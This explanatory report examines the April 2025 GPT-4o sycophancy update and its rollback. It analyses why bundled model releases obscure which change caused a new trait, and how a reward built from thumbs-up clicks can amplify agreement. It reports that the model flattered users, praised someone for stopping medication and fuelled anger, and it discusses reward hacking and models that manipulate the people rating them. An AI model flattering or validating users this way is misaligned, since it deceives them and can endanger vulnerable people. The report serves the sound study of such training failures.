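# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback and the problem of finding causes in bundled model updates

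## What happened in April 2025

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced in May 2024. By the spring of 2025 it was ChatGPT's default model. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the existing version with an updated one. Over the following weekend, users posted many examples on social media of ChatGPT calling them geniuses, praising hopeless business plans and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday, April 28, and published two explanations by the end of that week.

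Neither explanation establishes why the model changed. The April release was a bundled update, which combines several separately developed changes in one model release. Each change, such as a new way of scoring answers in training or a newer set of training data, is called a component. OpenAI named some of the components and suggested that they may have acted together, but it published no test that separates their effects. Employees, journalists and outside observers have pointed to other causes that OpenAI played down or left out of its account.

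### What counts as sycophancy

This behavior is usually called sycophancy. In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy* (2026) that recent AI research mostly drops the motive and treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's outputs. Beyond that, researchers agree on little about what the term covers. In the 70 papers reviewed, it refers to behaviors as different as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, praising a user's intelligence and leaving a false premise uncorrected. Of the 106 experts surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. They reliably recognized flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophantic but disagreed about softened criticism and a reassuring tone.

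This disagreement affects how sycophancy is measured. Ye and colleagues point to two benchmarks that rank Google's Gemini at opposite ends. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual objections, ranks it the most sycophantic model tested, while ELEPHANT, which examines how models validate people who ask for personal advice, ranks it the least. A claim that an update "increased sycophancy" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which behavior increased.

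In this report, sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Warmth alone does not qualify, and neither does agreeing with someone who is right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, with three conditions that must all be met. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a flattering self-description, the answer must shift toward that cue, and the shift must reduce accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction.

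The reported exchanges from April range from silly to alarming. In a mild one, a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation for which the paper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Willison (2025), highlights a Reddit user's plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the plan "absolutely brilliant" and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into it.

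The third example is far more serious. VentureBeat (2025) reproduced a prompt from an account on X that often criticizes AI. The user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT thanked the user, praised the decision as a sign of strength and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." The exchange clearly meets all three of Li and colleagues' conditions. The prompt invites the reader to share a delusion, ChatGPT goes along with it, and it praises the user for cutting off help when it should have urged them to contact a doctor.

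Screenshots like these are weak evidence of how often the model gave such answers, because people posted them for being striking and at least two of the three prompts look like deliberate provocations. They do show that the updated model could produce such answers, and there are also reports from ordinary use. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, the journalist Goldman described asking for feedback on an outline and getting back "amazing" and "a game-changer", along with compliments on "great instincts". The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which conceded in its longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts.

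The April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but sycophancy was neither new nor unique to OpenAI's models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 50% more than human respondents did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who talked with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and rated its answers as higher in quality. An account of the April update therefore has to explain why an existing tendency suddenly became strong enough for ordinary users to notice and object.

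### How OpenAI updated GPT-4o

In its longer explanation, OpenAI described how it makes a new version of the model. It starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of good answers written by humans or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

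The scores come from many reward signals. OpenAI says these measure things such as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. No user has seen a response that the model has just written, so developers normally train a second model on past ratings to predict how users would rate it. OpenAI has not described its own method.

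The finished model's behavior depends on all the reward signals and their relative weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone submits a poor business plan and the model drafts two answers. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on a signal based on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone. If the training system adds the second signal with weight *w*, the totals become 0.8 + 0.3*w* for the candid answer and 0.5 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one, so the flattering answer wins when *w* exceeds 0.5. Below that value, the second signal only narrows the candid answer's lead. OpenAI has not published its formula, and a weighted sum is only the simplest possibility. Someone who knows that a company added a reward signal can therefore infer little about its effect without also knowing its weight.

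By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, though it did not say which ones. Its release notes list six updates to the model from August 2024 through April 25, 2025, and they show some precedent for most of what later went into the April bundle. The September 2024 update changed how the model stored key parts of a conversation. In January 2025 OpenAI moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 and also noted more enthusiastic use of emoji. The March 27 update was supposed to make the model feel "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative". OpenAI said that users tended to prefer the August 2024 version, but that it could not state exactly how the responses differed because measuring such differences was still a research problem.

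According to OpenAI, an update often contains many minor adjustments, which its staff test independently and then combine into a single model that is considered for launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes, and that OpenAI released the one called HH internally.

Before launch, OpenAI checked a candidate model in four ways. Offline evaluations ran it on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. In hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff chatted with the model and judged how it behaved. Safety evaluations mainly tested for direct harm a malicious user could do with the model, but also covered its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, a small number of randomly chosen users got the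 new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and usage with those of users on the old one.

None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before launching the update tracked sycophancy. The other results were good, so OpenAI launched it even though some testers had said the model felt slightly off.

### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday, April 25. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT, not to outside developers, and that OpenAI offered no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. Because of this restriction to ChatGPT, outside researchers lacked the usual means of running controlled tests on the model while it was live.

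OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend, and says it was clear by Sunday, April 27, that the model's behavior fell short of expectations. Altman wrote that night that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and promised fixes, some of them the same day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, which users do not normally see. Changes to the prompt take effect quickly because they require no retraining.

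On Monday, April 28, OpenAI started a full rollback to the previous version, known internally as GG. It had released GG in late March, and Altman's complaint had covered that version too. The rollback took about 24 hours because, OpenAI said, it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday, April 29, Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later that day (The Decoder, 2025).

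ChatGPT ran in several configurations over those few days, and anyone who uses screenshots as evidence needs to distinguish between them. A conversation from Saturday came from the new model with its original system prompt. One from Monday could have come from the new model with the altered prompt. On Tuesday, a free user and a paying user might have been talking to different models. Most of the posts that circulated don't show which configuration was used or what ChatGPT had stored about the user from earlier chats.

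### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published the first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company attributed the problem to one kind of mistake, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time, so the model drifted toward answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI added that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Willison called the explanation "relatively thin", which seems fair. The post omitted the update's changes to memory and training data.

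OpenAI published a second, far more detailed explanation on Friday, May 2. OpenAI wrote that the update had included candidate improvements "to better incorporate user feedback, memory, and fresher data, among others". The user-feedback change added a reward signal (the "user-feedback reward" in later sections) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Memory lets ChatGPT carry information about a user from one conversation into another. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, the main score in training, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

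The two explanations and the original release note do not describe the same set of changes.

| Change | Release note, April 25 | First explanation, April 29 | Second explanation, May 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | No mention | Too much weight on short-term feedback | New reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks |
| Memory | Better timing in saving memories | No mention | Yes, with no detail on the change |
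| Fresher data | No mention | No mention | Yes, with no detail |
| Problem-solving in science and mathematics | Yes | No mention | No mention |
| Personality | More "proactive", better at guiding conversations | Adjustments to make the default personality more intuitive and effective | No separate component |
| Further changes | No mention | No mention | "Among others" |

Some of the gaps may be harmless. The work on science and mathematics could fall under "among others", and the more proactive style could be a result of the new reward signal rather than a separate component. But a more proactive style is an obvious possible cause of complaints about an overeager chatbot, and OpenAI did not explain in its May 2 account where that style came from. The company conceded that its release notes had not contained enough information about the changes.

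OpenAI's statements also leave it unclear how new the thumbs data was. On April 29 the company presented thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as something it already used to teach its models. Three days later it described an additional reward signal built on those clicks. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI had used the data differently before April, or given it less weight, but the company has not explained the difference.

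OpenAI has never published the full list of components or the weights of the reward signals before or after the update. It has also not said what its primary reward signal measures or released test results for any single component. The closest it has come to reporting such results is its remark that the changes "had looked beneficial individually". Since its launch process had no sycophancy evaluation at the time, this probably means that each change did well on other measures, such as usefulness or user preference. It is not evidence that each change, taken alone, had no effect on sycophancy.

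This leaves five possible explanations. The simplest is that the user-feedback reward taught the model to flatter because people tend to give flattery a thumbs-up. OpenAI's first post and the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave similar accounts. The second, favored in OpenAI's second post, is that several changes acted together, and perhaps none was enough to cause the behavior alone. The third is that much of the trouble came from outside the new reward, in memory or the system prompt. When the first fix went out, an OpenAI model designer publicly blamed the system prompt for unintended effects. The fourth is that OpenAI chose the candidate version users liked best, which happened to be the most flattering. The fifth is that the April update continued a trend that began with earlier versions of GPT-4o, in which case a search confined to the April components would miss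 part of the cause.

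## Why a bundled release hides the cause of a new trait

All five explanations fit the most visible facts. ChatGPT became far more flattering when OpenAI shipped the April update, and OpenAI described the answers as more balanced after it restored the old version. Several possible causes changed together, so an observer cannot tell their effects apart, a problem statisticians call confounding. More screenshots do not help, because every conversation with the released model comes from a version with all the changes.

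### Three accounts of the same jump

Suppose a company ships three components, A, B and C, in one release, and the share of sycophantic answers rises from 10% to 40%. A single-cause explanation is that A adds all 30 percentage points and B and C add none. An additive explanation is that each component adds 10 points regardless of the others. A joint explanation is that the components have no effect alone or in pairs, but add 30 points when all three are present.

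The company can include or omit each component, which makes 2³ = 8 possible versions of the model. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers from each version.

| Components included | Single-cause account | Additive account | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old version) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A and B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
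| A and C | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| B and C | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| A, B and C (release) | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The accounts agree on the top and bottom rows, which are the only two versions users ever encounter. The other six versions exist only if someone trains them.

There are also more unknowns than the three letters suggest. Each component may have an effect when added to the old version by itself. Each of the three pairs may have an interaction, meaning an effect of the two together that differs from the sum of their separate effects, and so may the full set. That makes seven unknown effects, and the release supplies one equation for them:

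*e*(A) + *e*(B) + *e*(C) + *e*(AB) + *e*(AC) + *e*(BC) + *e*(ABC) = 30

The single-cause account sets *e*(A) to 30 and the other terms to zero, while the joint account does the same with *e*(ABC). Infinitely many other solutions also total 30, including some in which a component made the model less sycophantic. For example, A could add 50 points and B could remove 20.

Trials of psychological therapy face the same problem. Cognitive behavioral therapy combines several techniques, and a trial that randomly assigns patients to the whole course or to another treatment can show that the course works, but not which of the techniques helped, as Watkins and Newbold (2020) point out in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*. Randomization makes the two groups of patients alike, but it does not separate techniques that every patient in one group receives together. Likewise,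 even with a good measure of sycophancy, OpenAI's A/B test could not have shown which change caused it, because the test compared the old version with the whole bundle.

### What a rollback establishes

If a trait appears with a release and disappears when the company restores the old version, some difference between the two versions contributed to it. This pattern is evidence against the idea that the model had behaved this way all along and users had only just started sharing examples.

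A rollback reverses the whole release at once, so the release and the rollback both compare the top row of the table with the bottom row. The second comparison guards against coincidence but adds no information about the individual components. It does not show that every component contributed, or that any one of them was enough. It also does not show that the old version was free of sycophancy. In the example, the old version still gives a sycophantic answer one time in ten.

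The April comparison was also messier than the invented one, because chats from before and after the rollback may differ in system prompt as well as model. OpenAI's longer explanation gives no rate of sycophantic answers for either version.

A rollback is still a reasonable remedy because it works without a diagnosis, removing the harmful and harmless components together. However, the company loses whatever was useful in the bundle and does not learn which parts it can safely ship again.

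### Removing and adding components

To learn more, someone has to build at least one of the missing versions. In a leave-one-out test, the developer builds the bundle without one component and measures the trait again. In an add-one test, the developer adds a single component to the old version. Psychotherapy researchers call these dismantling and additive studies.

Leaving out A gives 10% on the single-cause account, 30% on the additive account and 10% on the joint account. A result of 30% would therefore point to the additive account, but a result of 10% would not tell the other two apart. Leaving out B as well would do so, since the rate stays at 40% if A is the only cause and falls to 10% if the effect needs all three. A developer who leaves out each component in turn gets a different pattern for each account:

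| Component left out | Single-cause account | Additive account | Joint account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Adding only A gives 40%, 20% and 10% under the three accounts, so this one test separates them. But that depends on picking the right component, because adding only B gives 10%, 20% and 10%, which again doesn't distinguish the single-cause account from the joint one.

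Each kind of test can miss a cause. Suppose any one of the three components is enough to push the rate to 40%, and the others then add nothing. Leaving out A, B or C in turn would never lower the rate, so a developer might conclude that all three were harmless. Add-one tests would show that each one raises the rate. On the joint account, however, add-one tests mislead, because each component looks harmless by itself. Even if OpenAI's separate tests of its adjustments had measured sycophancy, they could have missed an effect that appeared only in combination, the kind of effect OpenAI later suggested.

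Both blind spots have counterparts in AI research. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model, the kind of model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. They took 18,537 answers, deleted some of the formatting and had the reward model score the answers again. The average score fell by 0.174 standard deviations without headings and bold type, by 0.028 without list markers, and by 0.485 without either. The drop from removing both was 2.4 times the sum of the separate drops, so someone who removed only one kind of formatting at a time would have badly underestimated formatting's total effect on the score. The experiment tested features of finished answers, but the same arithmetic applies to removing components from a release.

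Testing improvements one at a time can also mislead, by overstating their combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much computing power various advances in model design save. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the paper found only a 7.9-fold gain when the advances were combined in one model.

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five design changes in small language models and found that the large gains mostly added up, so interactions do not always dominate. But one change, a gate on the model's attention mechanism, looked like an improvement when added alone to the basic model, where it reduced the prediction error by 0.019 units. Averaged over 16 combinations of the five changes, its effect was close to zero.

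Statisticians call that average a main effect. It is the mean result across versions with a component minus the mean across versions without it. In the invented example, A's main effect is 30 points on the single-cause account, 10 on the additive one, and 7.5 on the joint one, where the four versions with A average 17.5% and the four without it average 10%. So a component can have a main effect even though it does nothing alone, and anyone who reads the main effect without the interactions will misunderstand how the component works.

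Removing components from a bundle does not always reveal a main effect. Watkins and Newbold discuss a well-known trial of therapy for depression in which one group of patients received three techniques, another received two of them, and a third received only behavioral activation, which schedules rewarding activities. The groups did not differ significantly, but all of them had received behavioral activation. Watkins and Newbold note that the trial covered three of the eight possible combinations and therefore could not show what behavioral activation contributed, though some observers concluded that it was sufficient alone.

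A full factorial experiment tests every combination of components. With three components, there are eight combinations, which the old version, the full bundle, and the leave-one-out and add-one versions already cover. With seven, there are 128. A trial of internet-based therapy that Watkins and Newbold describe tested seven techniques using only 32 of the 128 combinations, a design known as a fractional factorial. This design assumes that interactions among many components are negligible, because it cannot fully separate them from simpler effects. Sengupta's experiment had the same limit. It used half of the 32 possible combinations, so the measured effect of the attention gate also includes any interaction among the other four changes, and Sengupta notes that repeating the runs cannot separate the two. A developer who suspects something like the joint account should be wary of a design that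 assumes such interactions are negligible.

### Dividing the blame

After a failure, people tend to want one number for each component, such as how many of the 30 points A caused. The best-known way to calculate this is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. It is a component's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the components to the old version.

Three components can be added in six orders. On the single-cause account, A adds 30 points wherever it comes in the order, so the Shapley values are 30 for A and 0 for B and C. On the additive account, each component always adds 10 points, so each value is 10. On the joint account, the first two components add nothing and the last adds all 30 points. Each component comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is the average, (2 × 30) / 6 = 10.

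The components therefore get the same shares of blame whether their effects are additive or joint, but the two cases call for different repairs. Dropping any one component solves the problem completely if the effects are joint, but if they are additive, the model still gives sycophantic answers 30% of the time.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) proved the general rule behind this. A component's Shapley value contains its separate effect, half of every interaction it has with one other component, a third of every interaction among three, and so on. They were studying how much each input feature contributes to a model's prediction, but the formula applies to any set of contributors. The individual values therefore don't show whether separate effects or interactions produced them. A component with real effects can also receive a value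 of zero. Suppose an update has only two components, A and B, and A raises sycophancy by 10 points in the old version but lowers it by 10 points once B is present. A's average contribution is zero, even though adding A changes sycophancy in both cases.

The calculation also saves no work, because an exact Shapley value requires the rate for all eight versions, and anyone who has those rates can see the interactions directly. Bordt and von Luxburg propose an extended family of values that reports interactions separately. This avoids the ambiguity but no longer gives a single number for each change.

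Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the result of a leave-one-out test without retraining. Their method, described in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, uses records saved during training to calculate how a finished model would have behaved if one training stage had been skipped. They checked the estimates by retraining image and text classifiers without that stage. In three-stage tests on photographs of faces, online comments and chest X-rays, the correlation between the estimated and actual results ranged from 0.55 to 0.98.

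This method fits a case like April poorly, though it would appeal to a company investigating a bundle. It adds up the estimated effects of individual training steps, so it leaves out interactions between stages. It also needs stages that can be skipped, and a new reward signal that scores the same answers in the same steps as the existing signals is not a separate stage. Zhang and colleagues found that the method was worse at identifying the affected steps when corrupted examples were scattered evenly through training than when they were concentrated in a few steps. They regard its use on large models as an open question.

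### When several traits arrive together

A release can bring more than one new trait. The April update, for example, made the model flatter users and fuel their anger. Such traits may have a shared mechanism, meaning that one cause produces both, or they may only co-occur, meaning that separate causes happened to ship in the same release.

Suppose the model in the invented example also starts to use far more emoji. The two traits share a mechanism if A causes both, but merely co-occur if A causes the flattery and B causes the emoji. In either case, both traits rise with the release and fall with the rollback. The developer could distinguish the cases by leaving out only A and measuring both traits, since the emoji would fall along with the flattery if they share a mechanism and stay if they merely co-occur.

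Shared mechanisms can be hard to guess from a component's purpose. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding it only for correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were no suggestions, it showed almost no such tendency. Agreeing with the suggestion had often coincided with being correct, so training strengthened both.

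They describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed to study evolution. For a trait that one can score from the answer alone,

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here Δ*T* is the change in the trait's average level over a training step, *s* is the trait score of an answer, and *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. If the answers that become more likely also tend to show the trait, the covariance is positive and the trait's average level rises, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Soubki and colleagues compare this to a Soviet experiment that bred foxes only for tameness and also produced floppy ears and spotted coats. Following a wrong hint in arithmetic is a narrow form of sycophancy, and results from a very small model are weak evidence about GPT-4o. Still, the result is a reason not to rule out a component as a cause just because its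 purpose had nothing to do with pleasing users.

Wang and colleagues found a similar link in their training experiments. They edited reward models to change the value of headings, lists, summaries and lists of resources, and the length of the trained models' answers changed too. The altered values of those features explained only 7% of the change in length, while the covariance between length and the change in total reward explained 84%. They interpret this to mean that longer answers that had headings also received more reward from a reward model that favored headings.

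One change can even move two traits in opposite directions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods for making a model behave more consistently reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, but increased sycophancy. The increase was strongest in pretrained models and nearly absent in models that had already learned to follow instructions. The same component may therefore affect different models differently, which is another reason a test on one version may not apply to another.

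### Noise between training runs

The example has so far assumed that a recipe always produces the same model, but training involves chance. Engineers set a number called the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the training data, and two runs that differ only in the seed produce somewhat different models.

Differences between training runs can be larger than the effect researchers are looking for. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing ways to train models to reason in Greek before they repeated one recipe with three random seeds (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026). The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured. Asking each model more questions would have made its score more precise, but it would not have shown what another run would have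 produced.

Behavioral traits also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models trained on the same data with different seeds, and in some cases found substantial differences in how harmful their answers were. In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a behavioral measure, so even the direction of the effect depended on the seed. The difference between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards being compared. The severity of the problem varies. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its training with three seeds, and the typical variation in how often models agreed with a political party ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three models all reasoned in Greek, despite their differences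 in accuracy.

A rollback restores an earlier model without training a new one, so it cannot show whether the new recipe reliably produces flattery or whether one run came out unusually flattering.

Noise affects tests of individual components more than it affects the comparison between the old and new versions. Suppose that the sycophancy rate in the invented example varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the figure that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found for accuracy. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √2, or about 6.2 points. A jump of 30 points is nearly five times that, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But on the additive account, leaving out A lowers the rate by only 10 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Estimating the three-way interaction takes all eight versions, and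 with one run of each, the estimate has a standard deviation of 4.4 × √8, or about 12.4 points. A developer who wanted a 90% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two versions would need about five training runs of each, by the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use.

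## Did the reward from users' thumbs-up clicks cause it?

The user-feedback reward is the most often blamed part of the April update, and the case against it is stronger than against any other single change. OpenAI has named it as a contributor, and researchers can explain in detail how such a reward would teach a model to flatter. But OpenAI has not released results from a version of the April model without that reward, so the case depends on reports from inside the company, theory and experiments on other models.

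### Who blames the reward

The most direct blame for user feedback comes from inside OpenAI. On Monday, April 28, the teams that work on ChatGPT met at the company's San Francisco offices to find out what had gone wrong with HH, the version released three days earlier. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This fits the user-feedback reward, though the article does not mention a reward by name, or say who described the finding or how the teams reached it. They might have trained a new version with less weight on user feedback, compared HH with the other candidate versions, or read through the training recipe and picked the most likely cause. Retraining would give much better evidence than reading the recipe, but OpenAI had little time for it before Tuesday, when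 it blamed short-term feedback in its first explanation.

OpenAI was more cautious in its longer explanation that Friday. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this had probably amplified the shift, but it treated the new reward as one of several contributors.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this reward model had probably been too easy to exploit. He considered the episode an error in training and evaluation, and disagreed with colleagues who thought OpenAI had made GPT-4o flattering on purpose.

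Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. This is a warning about the method more than an explanation of what happened in the April update. Lowe also took OpenAI to mean that it had added this kind of reward for the first time, but OpenAI's two explanations leave this unclear.

Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in November 2023, made the broadest claim, that OpenAI's way of training on user feedback would inevitably lead to more incidents like this one. He argued that a model that learns to cheat on a mathematics test does little harm, but one rewarded based on people's reactions will learn to manipulate them.

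Lambert, Lowe and Shear were all responding to what OpenAI had published. Their agreement shows that people who know the field find the explanation plausible, but it adds no new observations of the April model.

### From clicks to a predictor of approval

Users rarely click feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs ratings on about 200 turns of conversation, or 0.6%, in a chat tool for software developers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, called a Love reaction. OpenAI has not published a figure for ChatGPT.

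The people who click also tend to be either very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) warns that a simple average of their ratings can differ from a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points. Lambert thought it obvious that people click thumbs-down in frustration, but had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. If someone who enjoys a compliment clicks and someone who finds it slightly irritating does nothing, the data will include only the first reaction.

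Users can also rate advice before they know how it turns out. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant can click thumbs-up at once, but may need months to discover that the advice was bad, and is unlikely to go back and change the rating. Han and colleagues also found that their predictor of Love reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom react warmly when a chatbot turns them down.

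Ratings from real users give some support to the worry that people approve of answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. These conversations had a higher thumbs-up rate than usual. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation. But the higher rate covers other kinds of conversation too, so it does not show how much users liked the sycophancy itself.

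Developers then have to turn clicks into a score for answers that no user has seen. The standard method uses comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the developers train a reward model to give the answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂ such that

*P*(answer 1 preferred) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)), which converts any number into a probability. The full model, known as Bradley-Terry, depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that raises both equally, such as an easy question or a user in a good mood, cancels out.

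A click on a thumb concerns a single answer, so there is no difference to take. The developers can instead train a classifier that reads the conversation and the answer and estimates the probability *u* of a thumbs-up. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

−[*s* log *u* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *u*)]

The label *s* is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, so the classifier does well if it predicts clicks accurately, whatever caused them. If people tend to click at the end of a pleasant conversation, the classifier will learn to associate goodbyes with approval, even if no one clicked because of a goodbye. This is another case of confounding, this time in the reward itself. Lambert thought OpenAI had probably used single ratings this way, which would be unusual but possible. OpenAI has not confirmed it.

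Some of these errors do little damage. Reinforcement learning often compares several drafts of an answer to the same prompt. If the classifier predicts more clicks when the conversation is already cheerful, every draft gets the same bonus and their ranking doesn't change. The harmful errors involve things the model can change in its answer, such as how warmly it praises the user.

### When reinforcement learning amplifies agreement

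In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on a reward makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general method of training on a reward model that has learned from people's judgments. The three researchers consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and give each answer a score *A* from 0 to 1 for how strongly it endorses the falsehood. A model's sycophancy is the average of *A* over such prompts and the model's answers. This is narrower than the behavior users complained about in April, since it leaves out gratuitous compliments, but the mathematics works for any trait that can be scored.

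In their idealized version of training, the probability of each answer changes in proportion to exp(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. The change in agreement on a prompt is then

Δ*A* = Cov(*A*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

The covariance is taken over the answers the model would have given before this training, and *Z* is the average of exp(β*r*) over those answers. The covariance is positive if answers that endorse the false claim also tend to receive high rewards. This is the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used, with exp(β*r*)/*Z* as the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability.

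Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 10% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the endorsement rate to 23% with β = 1, 45% with β = 2, and 69% with β = 3. If corrections score one point more instead, the rate falls to 1.5% with β = 2. Training can therefore make the same model more or less sycophantic, depending on which answers the reward favors.

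When β is small and each answer either endorses the claim or corrects it, the formula simplifies to

Δ*A* ≈ β × *p*(1 − *p*) × (mean reward of endorsements − mean reward of corrections)

where *p* is the share of endorsements before training. This helps explain why flattery is a cheap way to raise a score. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is nearly zero for something the model almost never does, so training has little to work with. GPT-4o already flattered people some of the time. And a compliment fits almost any prompt, whereas a model that wants a higher score for correctness has to solve a different problem each time.

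Lambert made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning will always climb the simplest reward available. That does not follow from the formula, because the outcome depends on the total reward, which depends on how each signal is weighted.

Strong training can also reverse the result of weak training. Suppose all corrections score 0.5, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and 5% score 4. Endorsements have the lower mean, 0.2, and at β = 0.1 their share falls from 10% to 9.8%. But at β = 1 it doubles to 20%, because the few very high scores now dominate. A developer who trained lightly on such a reward and saw no harm could still get a more sycophantic model by training harder.

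Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models give higher scores to agreement. They took many factual questions that included a mistaken hint from the user. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

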